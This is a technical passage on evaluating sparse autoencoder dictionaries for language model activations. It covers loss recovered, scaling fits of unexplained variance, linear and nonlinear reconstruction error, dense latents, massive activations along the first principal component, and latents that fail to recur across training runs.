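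Both figures can be true of one dictionary because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose that the reducible part of a model's loss, the part that more training could remove, is 1 nat and is proportional to compute to the power $-0.05$. Cutting compute to a tenth multiplies it by $10^{0.05} = 1.12$, so the loss rises by only 0.12 nats. If zero ablation would raise the loss by 10 nats, the scores come out as follows:

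| Equivalent training compute | Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.12 | 98.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.26 | 97.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.41 | 95.9% |

On these assumptions, a model using a dictionary that recovers 96 percent of the loss would perform only as well as one trained with 0.1 percent of the compute. Each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less, so a rise in loss that cancels one tenfold increase in a weak model cancels several in a strong one.

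Researchers debated this measure in 2024. Supporters argued that a linear scale hides how much of a model's ability depends on the last fraction of a nat. Others objected that converting loss into compute requires a family of smaller models trained in the same way, which outsiders rarely have, and that the right curve is hard to establish even with those models. A more basic objection was that a dictionary might still be useful for finding features, no matter how much equivalent compute is lost by substituting it into the model. That seems right, and it is a reason to test dictionaries on the tasks people want them for, but it doesn't make loss recovered more informative.

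The 10 percent means only that GPT-4 with the reconstruction had the same average loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The two may still have behaved differently. It also doesn't mean that 90 percent of GPT-4's features were missing, since the relation between features and loss is unknown. The figure applies to a substitution at a single layer. Tracing a computation through several layers of latents requires substitutions at several places, and the damage may well add up.

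The loss and the FVU can also rank reconstructions differently. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues reported that their GPT-2 small dictionaries reconstructed the first token of a text with the lowest FVU. But at the layers where this token's activation vector is unusually long, substituting its reconstruction harmed the predictions more than substituting those of other tokens.

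A substitution score, even a perfect one, does not test the last stage, which is describing the latents in words. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many of the texts that activated their latents, especially for GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning. For GPT-2 small, they also tried to measure how much is lost in the descriptions. They replaced each latent's value with one predicted from a simple description (a pattern of tokens) and ran the rest of the model. The best results beat only a weak baseline, an explanation based on pairs of adjacent tokens.

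### A fit that levels off

Gao and colleagues also measured how reconstruction improves with size. They trained many dictionaries on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to the FVU as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$. With its constants worked out, the formula is roughly

$$\text{FVU}(n,k) = 0.607\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}.$$

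Only the first term depends on the dictionary's width. It shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. For 16 million latents with 128 active, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.18, so about three-quarters of the predicted FVU of 0.23 would remain however wide the dictionary became. According to the formula, a dictionary a thousand times wider, with 16 billion latents, would still have an FVU of 0.19.

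The formula describes dictionaries trained until they stop improving, but the researchers ran out of compute before the 16-million-latent dictionary reached that point. It also holds only for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

The constant term surprised Gao and colleagues because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any set of activations exactly. Such a term makes sense for a language model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They kept the term because the fit was substantially worse without it. They tentatively suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that a dictionary learns the less structured ones, including some that may be pure noise, much more slowly.

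They measured how slowly the error falls on noise by training dictionaries on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small's residual stream. The error fell as the width to the power $-0.04$, compared with about $-0.26$ for real GPT-2 small activations. Halving the error would take a dictionary about 14 times wider for the real activations and about 34 million times wider for the noise. Over any range of widths that researchers can train, the error on noise is therefore hard to distinguish from a constant.

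### Is the rest just rare features?

One optimistic view is that the error consists mostly of features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. The boroughs and the frequency rule both support this view, and so does a theory from 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few present in any one text. They then prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms will still learn the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is present, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers it whenever

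$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$th most common atom and $C$ doesn't depend on $m$. In other words, an atom has to be common relative to all the atoms beyond the first $m$ put together. The sum shrinks as $m$ grows, so larger dictionaries recover more and more of the list, starting from the top.

This isn't obvious, because a small dictionary might do better with latents for common combinations. Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk and can use only a few words. One word for the pair would save words until a tree appeared alone. Describing it would then take that word plus a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

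The proof requires that any two atoms sometimes appear without each other, that the number of active latents be set appropriately, and that training come within a constant factor of the best possible error. The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the $i$th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, a dictionary with a million latents is guaranteed to recover on the order of a thousand atoms. As the exponent falls from 2 toward 1, the value in Zipf's law, the guaranteed number shrinks to almost nothing. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

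Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two latents as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger one. When two dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of their directions matched. In the same comparison, the match rate for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, never exceeded 15 percent.

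Some of the latents without a stable match seem to be mixtures. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary was active on both mathematical transforms and the Transformers film franchise, and the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. This is good evidence that dictionaries find something stable, at least in embedding models and at widths far below 16 million. It is much weaker evidence about the error vector. The theory rests on the assumption that a representation contains only atoms, so anything a small dictionary leaves out must be atoms it hasn't learned or has learned imperfectly, and the matching tests examine only latents that some dictionary did learn.

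A more direct test of the optimistic view keeps the number of latents fixed and reduces the number of features they have to cover. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from Google's Gemma 2 models, using only medical text, about 195,000 examination and research questions. They compared these with general-purpose dictionaries of the same width from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance at every L0 tested. This would be expected if the general dictionaries had used their latents for common patterns and had none left for rare medical ones. But part of the gain may have come from putting all the questions into one uniform layout, which left fewer features of document structure to learn. A medical dictionary is also of little use to someone who doesn't know in advance which subject matters.

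The constant term in the GPT-4 fit is evidence against the simplest version of the optimistic view, that widening a dictionary with a fixed number of active latents steadily removes the remainder. Missing features could still be a large part of the problem, because a long tail of very rare features could also flatten the curve. Each would add so little to the average error that learning another million would barely lower it.

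A constant term could appear even if the dictionary had learned every feature, because tokens with more than $k$ features would still leave an error. The constant in the fit falls as $k$ rises, from 0.20 with 32 active latents to 0.18 with 128, although more active latents would also fit noise better. Features that lie along curves instead of single directions might also explain the constant.

The size of the constant is also uncertain. When Gao and colleagues fitted the FVU against training compute instead of width, they got a constant of 0.09, about half the value the other formula gives for 128 active latents. Both numbers are extrapolations to dictionaries that nobody has trained. Still, some flattening seems to be general, because Engels and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit the errors of dictionaries for Gemma 2.

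## The error of a Gemma 2 dictionary taken apart

The Gemma 2 models and their Gemma Scope dictionaries are public, so outsiders can examine the error vectors token by token. Engels and colleagues tried to predict each error vector from the corresponding activation to find out what the constant in the scaling fits consists of.

They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, along with Llama-3.1-8B and its own public dictionaries. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

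### Predicting what the dictionary dropped

The first regression looks for a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $c$ such that

$$e \approx Bx + c,$$

where $x$ is the activation and $e$ is the error vector. The score is $R^2$, the share of variance that the prediction explains. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. Engels and colleagues obtained values between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. Wider dictionaries and those with more active latents had less predictable errors.

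A matrix can compute half of what a dictionary fails to reconstruct, even though the dictionary's encoder receives the same activation. This is because the matrix can use every direction at once, while the dictionary can use only a few latents on each token.

Two small dictionaries show which errors a matrix can predict. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the first dictionary has a single latent, along $(1, 0)$. It cannot represent the second coordinate, so the activation $(3, 4)$ has the error $(0, 4)$. A matrix that keeps only the second coordinate predicts the error exactly for every token.

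The second dictionary is the narrow one from the earlier example worked by hand, with a latent along each axis but only one active per token. It reconstructs $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(0, 0)$ perfectly. A linear rule that gives zero error for these three activations gives zero everywhere, even if it includes a constant, but the error for $(3, 4)$ is $(3, 0)$. The dictionary has all the right directions, and its errors come from the limit of one active latent per token.

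Engels and colleagues therefore split the error vector in two. The linear error is the part that the matrix predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned, and possibly a dense part of the activation that no small set of latents can express. The nonlinear error would then come mostly from the dictionary selecting the wrong latents or giving them the wrong values.

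They checked this interpretation on a test case with known answers. They took a dictionary's reconstructions with some latents switched off, treated them as activations, and passed them through the dictionary again. They added random noise to the input to imitate a dense part, or to the output to imitate the dictionary's own mistakes. The regression separated the two well. Its estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and its estimate of the mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the output noise.

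The method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead. As they removed more features, the estimated nonlinear error first grew and then shrank, although they had added no mistakes. The split therefore depends on how a network's features are arranged, and the successful test assumed that those features are arranged like a dictionary's latents.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage could also explain the first regression's result. If a dictionary's only fault were making every reconstruction 10 percent too short, the error would be $0.1x$, and a matrix would predict it perfectly without finding any missing feature. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries avoid the penalty on large latents that causes shrinkage in ReLU dictionaries, but Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are still about 10 percent shorter than the activations.

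If the matrix had learned only to undo shrinkage, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, so the matrix must have learned something else as well.

A reconstruction can be too short even when every active latent has exactly the right value, because leaving out a component at right angles to the rest shortens the vector. A dictionary that omits 20 percent of the squared length in this way produces reconstructions with $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ of the original length, which is 11 percent too short.

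Changing the penalty may not be enough when features are common. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the conditions under which a standard dictionary recovers the true features. They found that it generally shrinks some features and loses others altogether unless the features are extremely sparse.

### Why the length of an error is predictable

The second regression predicts only the squared length of the error, $\|e\|^2$, from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. It works much better. Engels and colleagues give its $R^2$ as 0.70 to 0.95, though they also report low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the number of active latents or the model's loss, did worse in all but the earliest layers.

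A squared length is a sum of squares, so there is no obvious reason for a linear formula to predict it. The explanation starts from the assumption that the error is a sum of missing features,

$$e = \sum_i w_i\,y_i,$$

where the $y_i$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another and $w_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token. By Pythagoras's theorem, $\|e\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2$. Now suppose that each feature is either absent, with $w_i = 0$, or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. In both cases $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, and therefore

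$$\|e\|^2 = \sum_i s_i w_i = a \cdot x, \qquad a = \sum_i s_i y_i,$$

provided that the rest of the activation is at right angles to the missing features. For example, if two missing features have strengths 3 and 4, the vector $a$ is $(3, 4)$. It gives 9 when only the first is present, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are. All three are correct.

Real features vary in strength, which makes the formula approximate. Engels and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.73 between the predicted and true squared length when strengths follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This seems to be an arithmetic error, because their formula gives $6/\sqrt{44} = 0.90$. A correlation of 0.90 also fits their theory better, since it corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.82, in the middle of the measured range, while 0.73 would correspond to only 0.53.

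When the directions are only nearly at right angles, the squared length also contains a term $2\,w_i w_j\,(y_i \cdot y_j)$ for each pair of features. These terms are small if few features are active together and their directions barely overlap.

The predictable length of a dictionary's error is still only weak evidence that the dictionary is missing features. Suppose the errors were pure noise, but twice as long in computer code as in ordinary prose. Activations very likely contain a direction for code, so a linear formula could predict the error's length from the activations quite well, even though the error contained no features.

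### What a wider dictionary would leave

Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of seven widths, from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, for layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model. Engels and colleagues chose the ones with an L0 closest to 60 and fitted the FVU as a function of the width $W$:

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

They then added the linear prediction of the error to each reconstruction and measured what was still unexplained. This is the nonlinear error, and it came to about 0.122 of the variance at every width. The fit divides the error as follows:

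| Width | Total FVU | Linear, shrinking with width | Linear, constant | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to features that wider dictionaries gradually learn. If they are right, widening the dictionary from 16,000 to 1 million latents captures about three-quarters of what widening can capture, but reduces the total error by only 30 percent. Lowering the FVU to 0.19 would take roughly 850 million latents.

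Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. On individual tokens, too, the linear error tends to shrink as the dictionary gets wider, while the nonlinear error stays about the same.

The constants are given to three decimal places but are much less certain than that. The formula's three adjustable numbers were fitted to only seven dictionaries, and the constant 0.186 is an extrapolation to unlimited width. The floor of 0.122 applies only to dictionaries with about 60 active latents, since the nonlinear error falls when more latents are active. At four other layers of the two Gemma models, this error also seemed to fall somewhat with width, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

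Another problem with the scores is that Engels and colleagues calculate $R^2$ separately for each coordinate of a predicted vector and then average the results, so a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. Suppose an error vector has two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1, and the matrix predicts the second perfectly and the first not at all. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the matrix has explained only 10 percent of the squared length. Unlike the FVU, the average also depends on the choice of axes.

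An $R^2$ of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the error is linear as measured in the table. For the narrowest dictionary, the linear share in the table is 61 percent, while the researchers describe the linear and nonlinear parts as about equal. The different ways of averaging may explain the discrepancy.

### Are the two parts really different?

A regression can divide any vector, so the division needs independent support. Engels and colleagues first repeated the length test on each part. The nonlinear error's length was notably harder to predict than the linear error's, as one would expect if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features. But this result is partly built in, because the first regression had already removed whatever a matrix can extract.

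They also trained separate dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a 16,000-latent dictionary. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error. When a language model used written descriptions to predict when latents would be active, it did about 5 percentage points better on the latents from the linear error. Both differences favour the proposed interpretation, but they are small. If the linear error consisted mainly of ordinary features that the original dictionary had too few latents to capture, one might have expected a new dictionary to explain more than 46 percent of its variance.

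A test of the model's predictions gave less support to the idea that the nonlinear error is harmless. The researchers inserted the reconstruction into the model together with one part of the error at a time, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part, so the model evidently depends on the nonlinear error too.

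If the nonlinear error came from a poor encoder, a better one should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the standard encoder, which selects latents in a single step, with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that keeps the dictionary's directions but adds latents one by one and readjusts their values after each addition. It used the same number of latents on each token. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear floor fell only from 0.122 to 0.117. The encoder therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, at least if gradient pursuit comes close to the best possible encoding. The rest would have to come from the restriction to a few latents or from the directions themselves.

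The better encoder had a surprisingly large effect on the other constant. With gradient pursuit, the fit by Engels and colleagues became

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.136 + 2.342\,W^{-0.272}.$$

With the changed encoder, the linear error that would remain at unlimited width is $0.136 - 0.117 = 0.019$, less than a third of the earlier 0.064. The directions were the same in both cases, so either the encoder caused most of the earlier error or the extrapolation is too unstable to measure it. Either way, 0.064 is a poor estimate of how much dense structure the activations contain.

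Dictionaries for earlier parts of the network explained somewhat more of the nonlinear error. Gemma Scope also has dictionaries for the previous layer's residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs added to it. Reconstructions from these dictionaries, each used separately to predict the errors at layer 20, explained between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error and between 6 and 10 percent of the total error. Someone who traces a computation through several dictionaries could therefore attribute a little of the error to known latents in earlier parts of the network.

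The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error. This result is less impressive because the nonlinear error is calculated by subtracting the reconstruction and the linear error from the activation, so some relation between the reconstruction and the nonlinear error is almost inevitable.

### Does the error behave like noise?

An error could be large and still do little damage if it pointed in directions that don't affect later layers. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small. He compared the effect of replacing activations with their reconstructions to the effect of adding random vectors of the same length as the error. He measured the effect by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. In the residual stream, the dictionary's errors changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much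 as the random vectors did. The gap persisted when he replaced only one token's activation, so errors accumulating along the text don't fully explain it.

Gurnee called the errors pathological because a dictionary trained to make small errors seemed to make unusually harmful ones. But an error can very easily do more harm than a random vector of the same length, which was the standard of comparison. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream, and a random vector's squared length is spread evenly over all of them on average. Suppose that later layers respond to only 10 of these dimensions. The random vector would have 1.3 percent of its squared length there. If the activations had half their variance in those 10 dimensions and the dictionary's error were distributed the same way, the error would have 50 percent of its squared length there and would change the input those layers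 respond to by about six times as much.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), had used a more realistic kind of random vector in experiments on other perturbations. They drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved each real activation toward an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, noticed that this does unusual damage because the direction of the move is the artificial activation minus the original, which partly erases the original activation. They proposed using the difference between two other activations instead, and then repeated Gurnee's experiment.

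Each choice of random vector tests something different:

| Vector added to the activation | What the dictionary's error must exceed to look unusual |
|---|---|
| A uniformly random direction | The effect of a vector unrelated to the model's activations |
| An artificial activation minus the token's own | The effect of random variation combined with partial erasure |
| The difference of two artificial activations | The effect of noise with a realistic spread over directions |
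| The difference of two real activations | The effect of real features in a text where they don't belong |

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for uniformly random directions. Most of the gap disappeared when they instead compared the dictionary errors with either kind of difference between two other activations. At layer 6, the errors of several dictionaries had nearly the same effect as differences between artificial activations, but the comparison varied considerably between layers, and they didn't explain why. Engels and colleagues write that the effect disappears, which somewhat overstates the result.

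So the errors of GPT-2's dictionaries are probably not unusually harmful for their size and spread. This is only mildly reassuring, because if activations are sums of features, the differences between real activations consist of real features, and an error with the same effect as misplaced real features is hardly negligible. The average effect also can't show what the error contains, since differences between artificial activations, which are noise by construction, had almost the same effect as differences between real ones.

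The regressions on Gemma 2 give a better reason to doubt that the error is mere noise. Noise independent of the activation couldn't be predicted from it, so its $R^2$ would be zero. But the regressions don't rule out noise that is already part of the activation, because a matrix could extract that noise just as well as it could extract a missing feature.

A large error can also have little effect because of how the dictionary was trained. End-to-end dictionaries are trained to preserve the model's final predictions, and not only its activations. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, these dictionaries left long error vectors that barely changed the predictions. When the researchers stretched the vectors further, the effect stayed low up to a length of around 50 and then rose sharply. Two activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. An end-to-end dictionary can therefore have a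 high FVU while barely changing the model's predictions. This is useful for prediction, but such training does less to make the dictionary represent information that the model holds but doesn't use on the training text.

Related experiments suggest that choosing a realistic set of latents isn't enough to produce a realistic activation. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that real activations sit on plateaus, meaning that small random changes to them have less effect than changes to artificial activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports an attempt to build activations with the same property from a dictionary's latents. Matching the statistics and geometry of real latents made the synthetic activations more similar to real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus. The plateaus could depend on something in the error vector. They could equally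 depend on which latents occur together, because a random selection of latents needn't correspond to any possible text.

### A dense component

If a part of every activation is spread over many directions at once, a sparse dictionary will always struggle with it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) contains a proof for a simple case, in which a vector varies equally in $k$ dimensions and the dictionary has one direction for each. The $K$ largest coordinates then hold a share of the squared length on the order of at most

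$$\frac{K \log k}{k}.$$

With 60 active latents and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, this comes to about 14 percent. A single strong feature in the same activation doesn't cause this difficulty, because it takes only one latent. Wider dictionaries can do better than the limit in the proof, but they improve very slowly, as Gao and colleagues found with random data.

The latents that dictionaries learn include direct evidence of dense structure. Although dictionaries are designed for sparse features, some latents are dense, meaning they are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the training procedure creates them. They took a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the activations every direction that its dense latents span, and trained a new dictionary on the result. It had far fewer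 dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new dictionary learned dense latents again. Longer training didn't get rid of them either.

Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two of them to represent a quantity that is sometimes above its average and sometimes below. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived such pairs from the training objective alone when all the data lie along one line. The dictionary splits the line into two latents, but the line itself is in the network's activations.

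Many of these latents have a recognisable function. Sun and colleagues found some that track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant on almost every token. Another pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. The directions of this pair barely favour any particular token, but they add length to the residual stream. The model divides the stream by its length before making a prediction, so the extra length weakens all the other signals and makes the prediction less confident. When the researchers removed this pair, predictions became more confident, but this effect mostly vanished when they held the divisor fixed.

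A dictionary can be relieved of this structure. In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added a small side channel that runs in parallel with the sparse latents. In the notation used so far, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + U V x,$$

where $V$ reduces the activation to 24 numbers and $U$ turns them back into a vector. These 24 numbers are free to be nonzero on every token. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, the side channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent. At the same L0, the remaining latents also did better in tests that use a few latents to detect or change a named property.

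The channel absorbed mostly the directions of greatest variance and a few coordinates with unusually large values. When Deng and colleagues removed this component from the model's activations, the cross-entropy loss rose to about 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which are geometrically almost the same as the component, raised the loss to only 2.8 times normal. Removing the component also reduced the model's accuracy at telling the topics of exam questions apart from 98.7 percent to chance, although deleting 2,048 latents related to the topics had made almost no difference.

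If the intact model has a loss of about 2.5 nats, 7.5 times as much is about 19 nats. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.5 nats. Lost information alone wouldn't make the model worse than uniform guessing. It must also be assigning high probability to wrong tokens, probably because the later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training. The experiment shows that the model can't work without the component, but not that the component carries most of what the model has learned. The topic result is better evidence that the component carries some meaning.

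None of this yet identifies the constant in the scaling fits. Dense latents are part of the reconstruction, so the side channel mainly takes over what dictionaries already represented, though wastefully. Shi and colleagues regard a dense component as a proposed explanation of the constant, not an established one, and they note that a curve can flatten without reaching a floor. A more direct test would be to train dictionaries with the side channel at many widths, fit the same formula, and see whether the constant falls by more than the channel's own contribution. The 0.122 of nonlinear error would be the harder part to remove this way, because the side channel is itself a matrix, and a matrix applied to the activation failed to predict that error.

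## A dictionary that explains 99.96 percent of variance and misses a third of the content

The Gemma 2 dictionaries leave between a fifth and a third of the variance unexplained, but those that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, leave only 0.04 percent. Each of the Qwen dictionaries has 14,336 latents, of which 64 are active per token, and reconstructs the output of the model's middle layer.

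Substituting these reconstructions into the model raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.115 nats, even though their FVU is close to zero. The same kind of dictionary for Gemma 2 9B has an FVU 180 times as high, yet raises the loss by only 0.080 nats. The FVU is misleading here because almost all the variance in Qwen's activations lies along a single direction, which carries very little information about the text.

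### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that very few numbers inside language models are enormous, in some cases 100,000 times as large as others. They called these numbers massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single coordinate of the vector. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear on the first token of a text and on the first period or newline, in only two coordinates. Their values hardly depend on the text's content.

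In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced where massive activations come from. One or two early MLP layers write the huge values into the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the values persist until layers near the end cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the fourth and fifth write the values and the last two cancel them. Whether a token gets massive activations depends mostly on its position. About 98 percent of the tokens in Qwen's vocabulary get them when they come first in a text, but rarely do elsewhere.

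Models seem to use these values to manage attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard length, which makes all tokens with massive activations nearly identical. These tokens give the head a constant place to put surplus attention, known as an attention sink. Other designs can do this without values this large. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra rescaling step after each layer, its largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, while its predictions stayed as good and the sinks remained.

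The affected coordinates always grow together, in almost fixed ratios, so massive activations lie along one direction. That direction can account for most of the variance even though few tokens extend far along it. Suppose 1 percent of tokens extend 1,000 units along it, the others don't extend along it at all, and the variance in all other directions totals 100. The variance along the direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$, or 99 percent of the total.

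The direction of greatest variance is called the first principal component, or PC1. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, it accounts for 99.89 percent of the variance. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces PC1's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7 percent in Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations.

### Splitting the FVU

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 along PC1. Any error vector is the sum of a part along $v$ and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up. If $V$ is the total variance of the activations and $w$ is PC1's share of it, then

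$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2}{V} = w\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(v \cdot e)^2}{wV} + (1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_\perp\|^2}{(1-w)V}.$$

The two fractions on the right are FVUs in their own right, because each divides the error in some directions by the variance in the same directions. Delisle and Tan call the second one the content FVU, so the equation becomes

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

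This split goes by direction, unlike the split into linear and nonlinear error, which goes by what a matrix can predict.

The dictionaries reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3 percent of the squared error lying along it. The first term is therefore negligible, and the content FVU is roughly the total FVU divided by $1-w$. For Qwen, $w$ is 0.99888, and dividing by 0.00112 is the same as multiplying by about 890. The total FVU of 0.0370 percent becomes a content FVU of 33.0 percent. (The rounded figure of 0.04 percent would give 36.)

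A "dictionary" that copied PC1 and replaced everything else with its average would explain 99.89 percent of the variance (a total FVU of 0.11 percent) but lose all the content.

The name "content" is fair only if PC1 tells us little about the text. Delisle and Tan trained probes to classify texts by topic, sentiment and emotion. Probes on Qwen's activations were right 86.2 percent of the time with PC1 included and 86.3 percent with it removed. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38.7 percent, not far above chance. But Qwen needs PC1 to work, since fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. A dictionary must therefore reproduce PC1 to keep the model working, but doing so reveals very little about what the model represents.

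Public dictionaries differ in how much PC1 distorts their scores. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, and at most 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope. Some ratios in the original collection were higher, including 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, next to the layer for which Engels and colleagues fitted their constants. Their fits left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, so the 1.56 ratio may not apply to those fits.

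A dictionary can fail badly on extreme activations if developers leave them out of its training data, as happened with Qwen Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On ordinary test text, one Qwen Scope dictionary had a content FVU of 178, meaning that its squared error outside PC1 was 178 times the variance there. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8 percent of tokens with extreme activations, the content FVU fell to 0.25.

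### Important latents that do not recur

Training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other run. They measure a latent's importance by how much the loss rises when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, the most important latents were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

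Most of the top latents help to reconstruct PC1, which a dictionary can do in infinitely many ways. Suppose that PC1 is the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and the activation is $(6, 0, 0)$. A single latent along PC1 would reconstruct it, but so would two latents with the directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, each with the value 5:

$$5 \times (0.6,\, 0.8,\, 0) + 5 \times (0.6,\, -0.8,\, 0) = (6, 0, 0).$$

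Another run might learn $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, which work equally well. The cosine similarity between any latent from one run and any latent from the other is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so none counts as shared. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. About 65 of the roughly 3,000 latents in GPT-2's dictionaries are tiles.

Tiles look important because they depend on one another. If we set one of the first pair to zero, the other latent's sideways part no longer cancels. The reconstruction becomes $(3, -4, 0)$, which is wrong by 4 units in a direction unrelated to PC1. The real dictionaries seem to behave the same way. Removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents, one latent at a time, caused 97 percent as much damage as removing the whole latents in GPT-2, and 92 percent as much in Qwen.

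TopK training doesn't discourage tiles, because it limits only the number of active latents. A penalty on their values favours a latent along PC1, which needs a value of 6, over the pair of tiles, which needs a total of 10. With such a penalty, 95 percent of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred across runs, and the reconstruction was no worse. This doesn't quite confirm the explanation, because latents only partly aligned with PC1 still made up 73 percent of the top 50, and each dictionary had about 1,300 of them instead of 65. The penalty seems to have done more to make different runs produce the same tiles than to prevent tiling.

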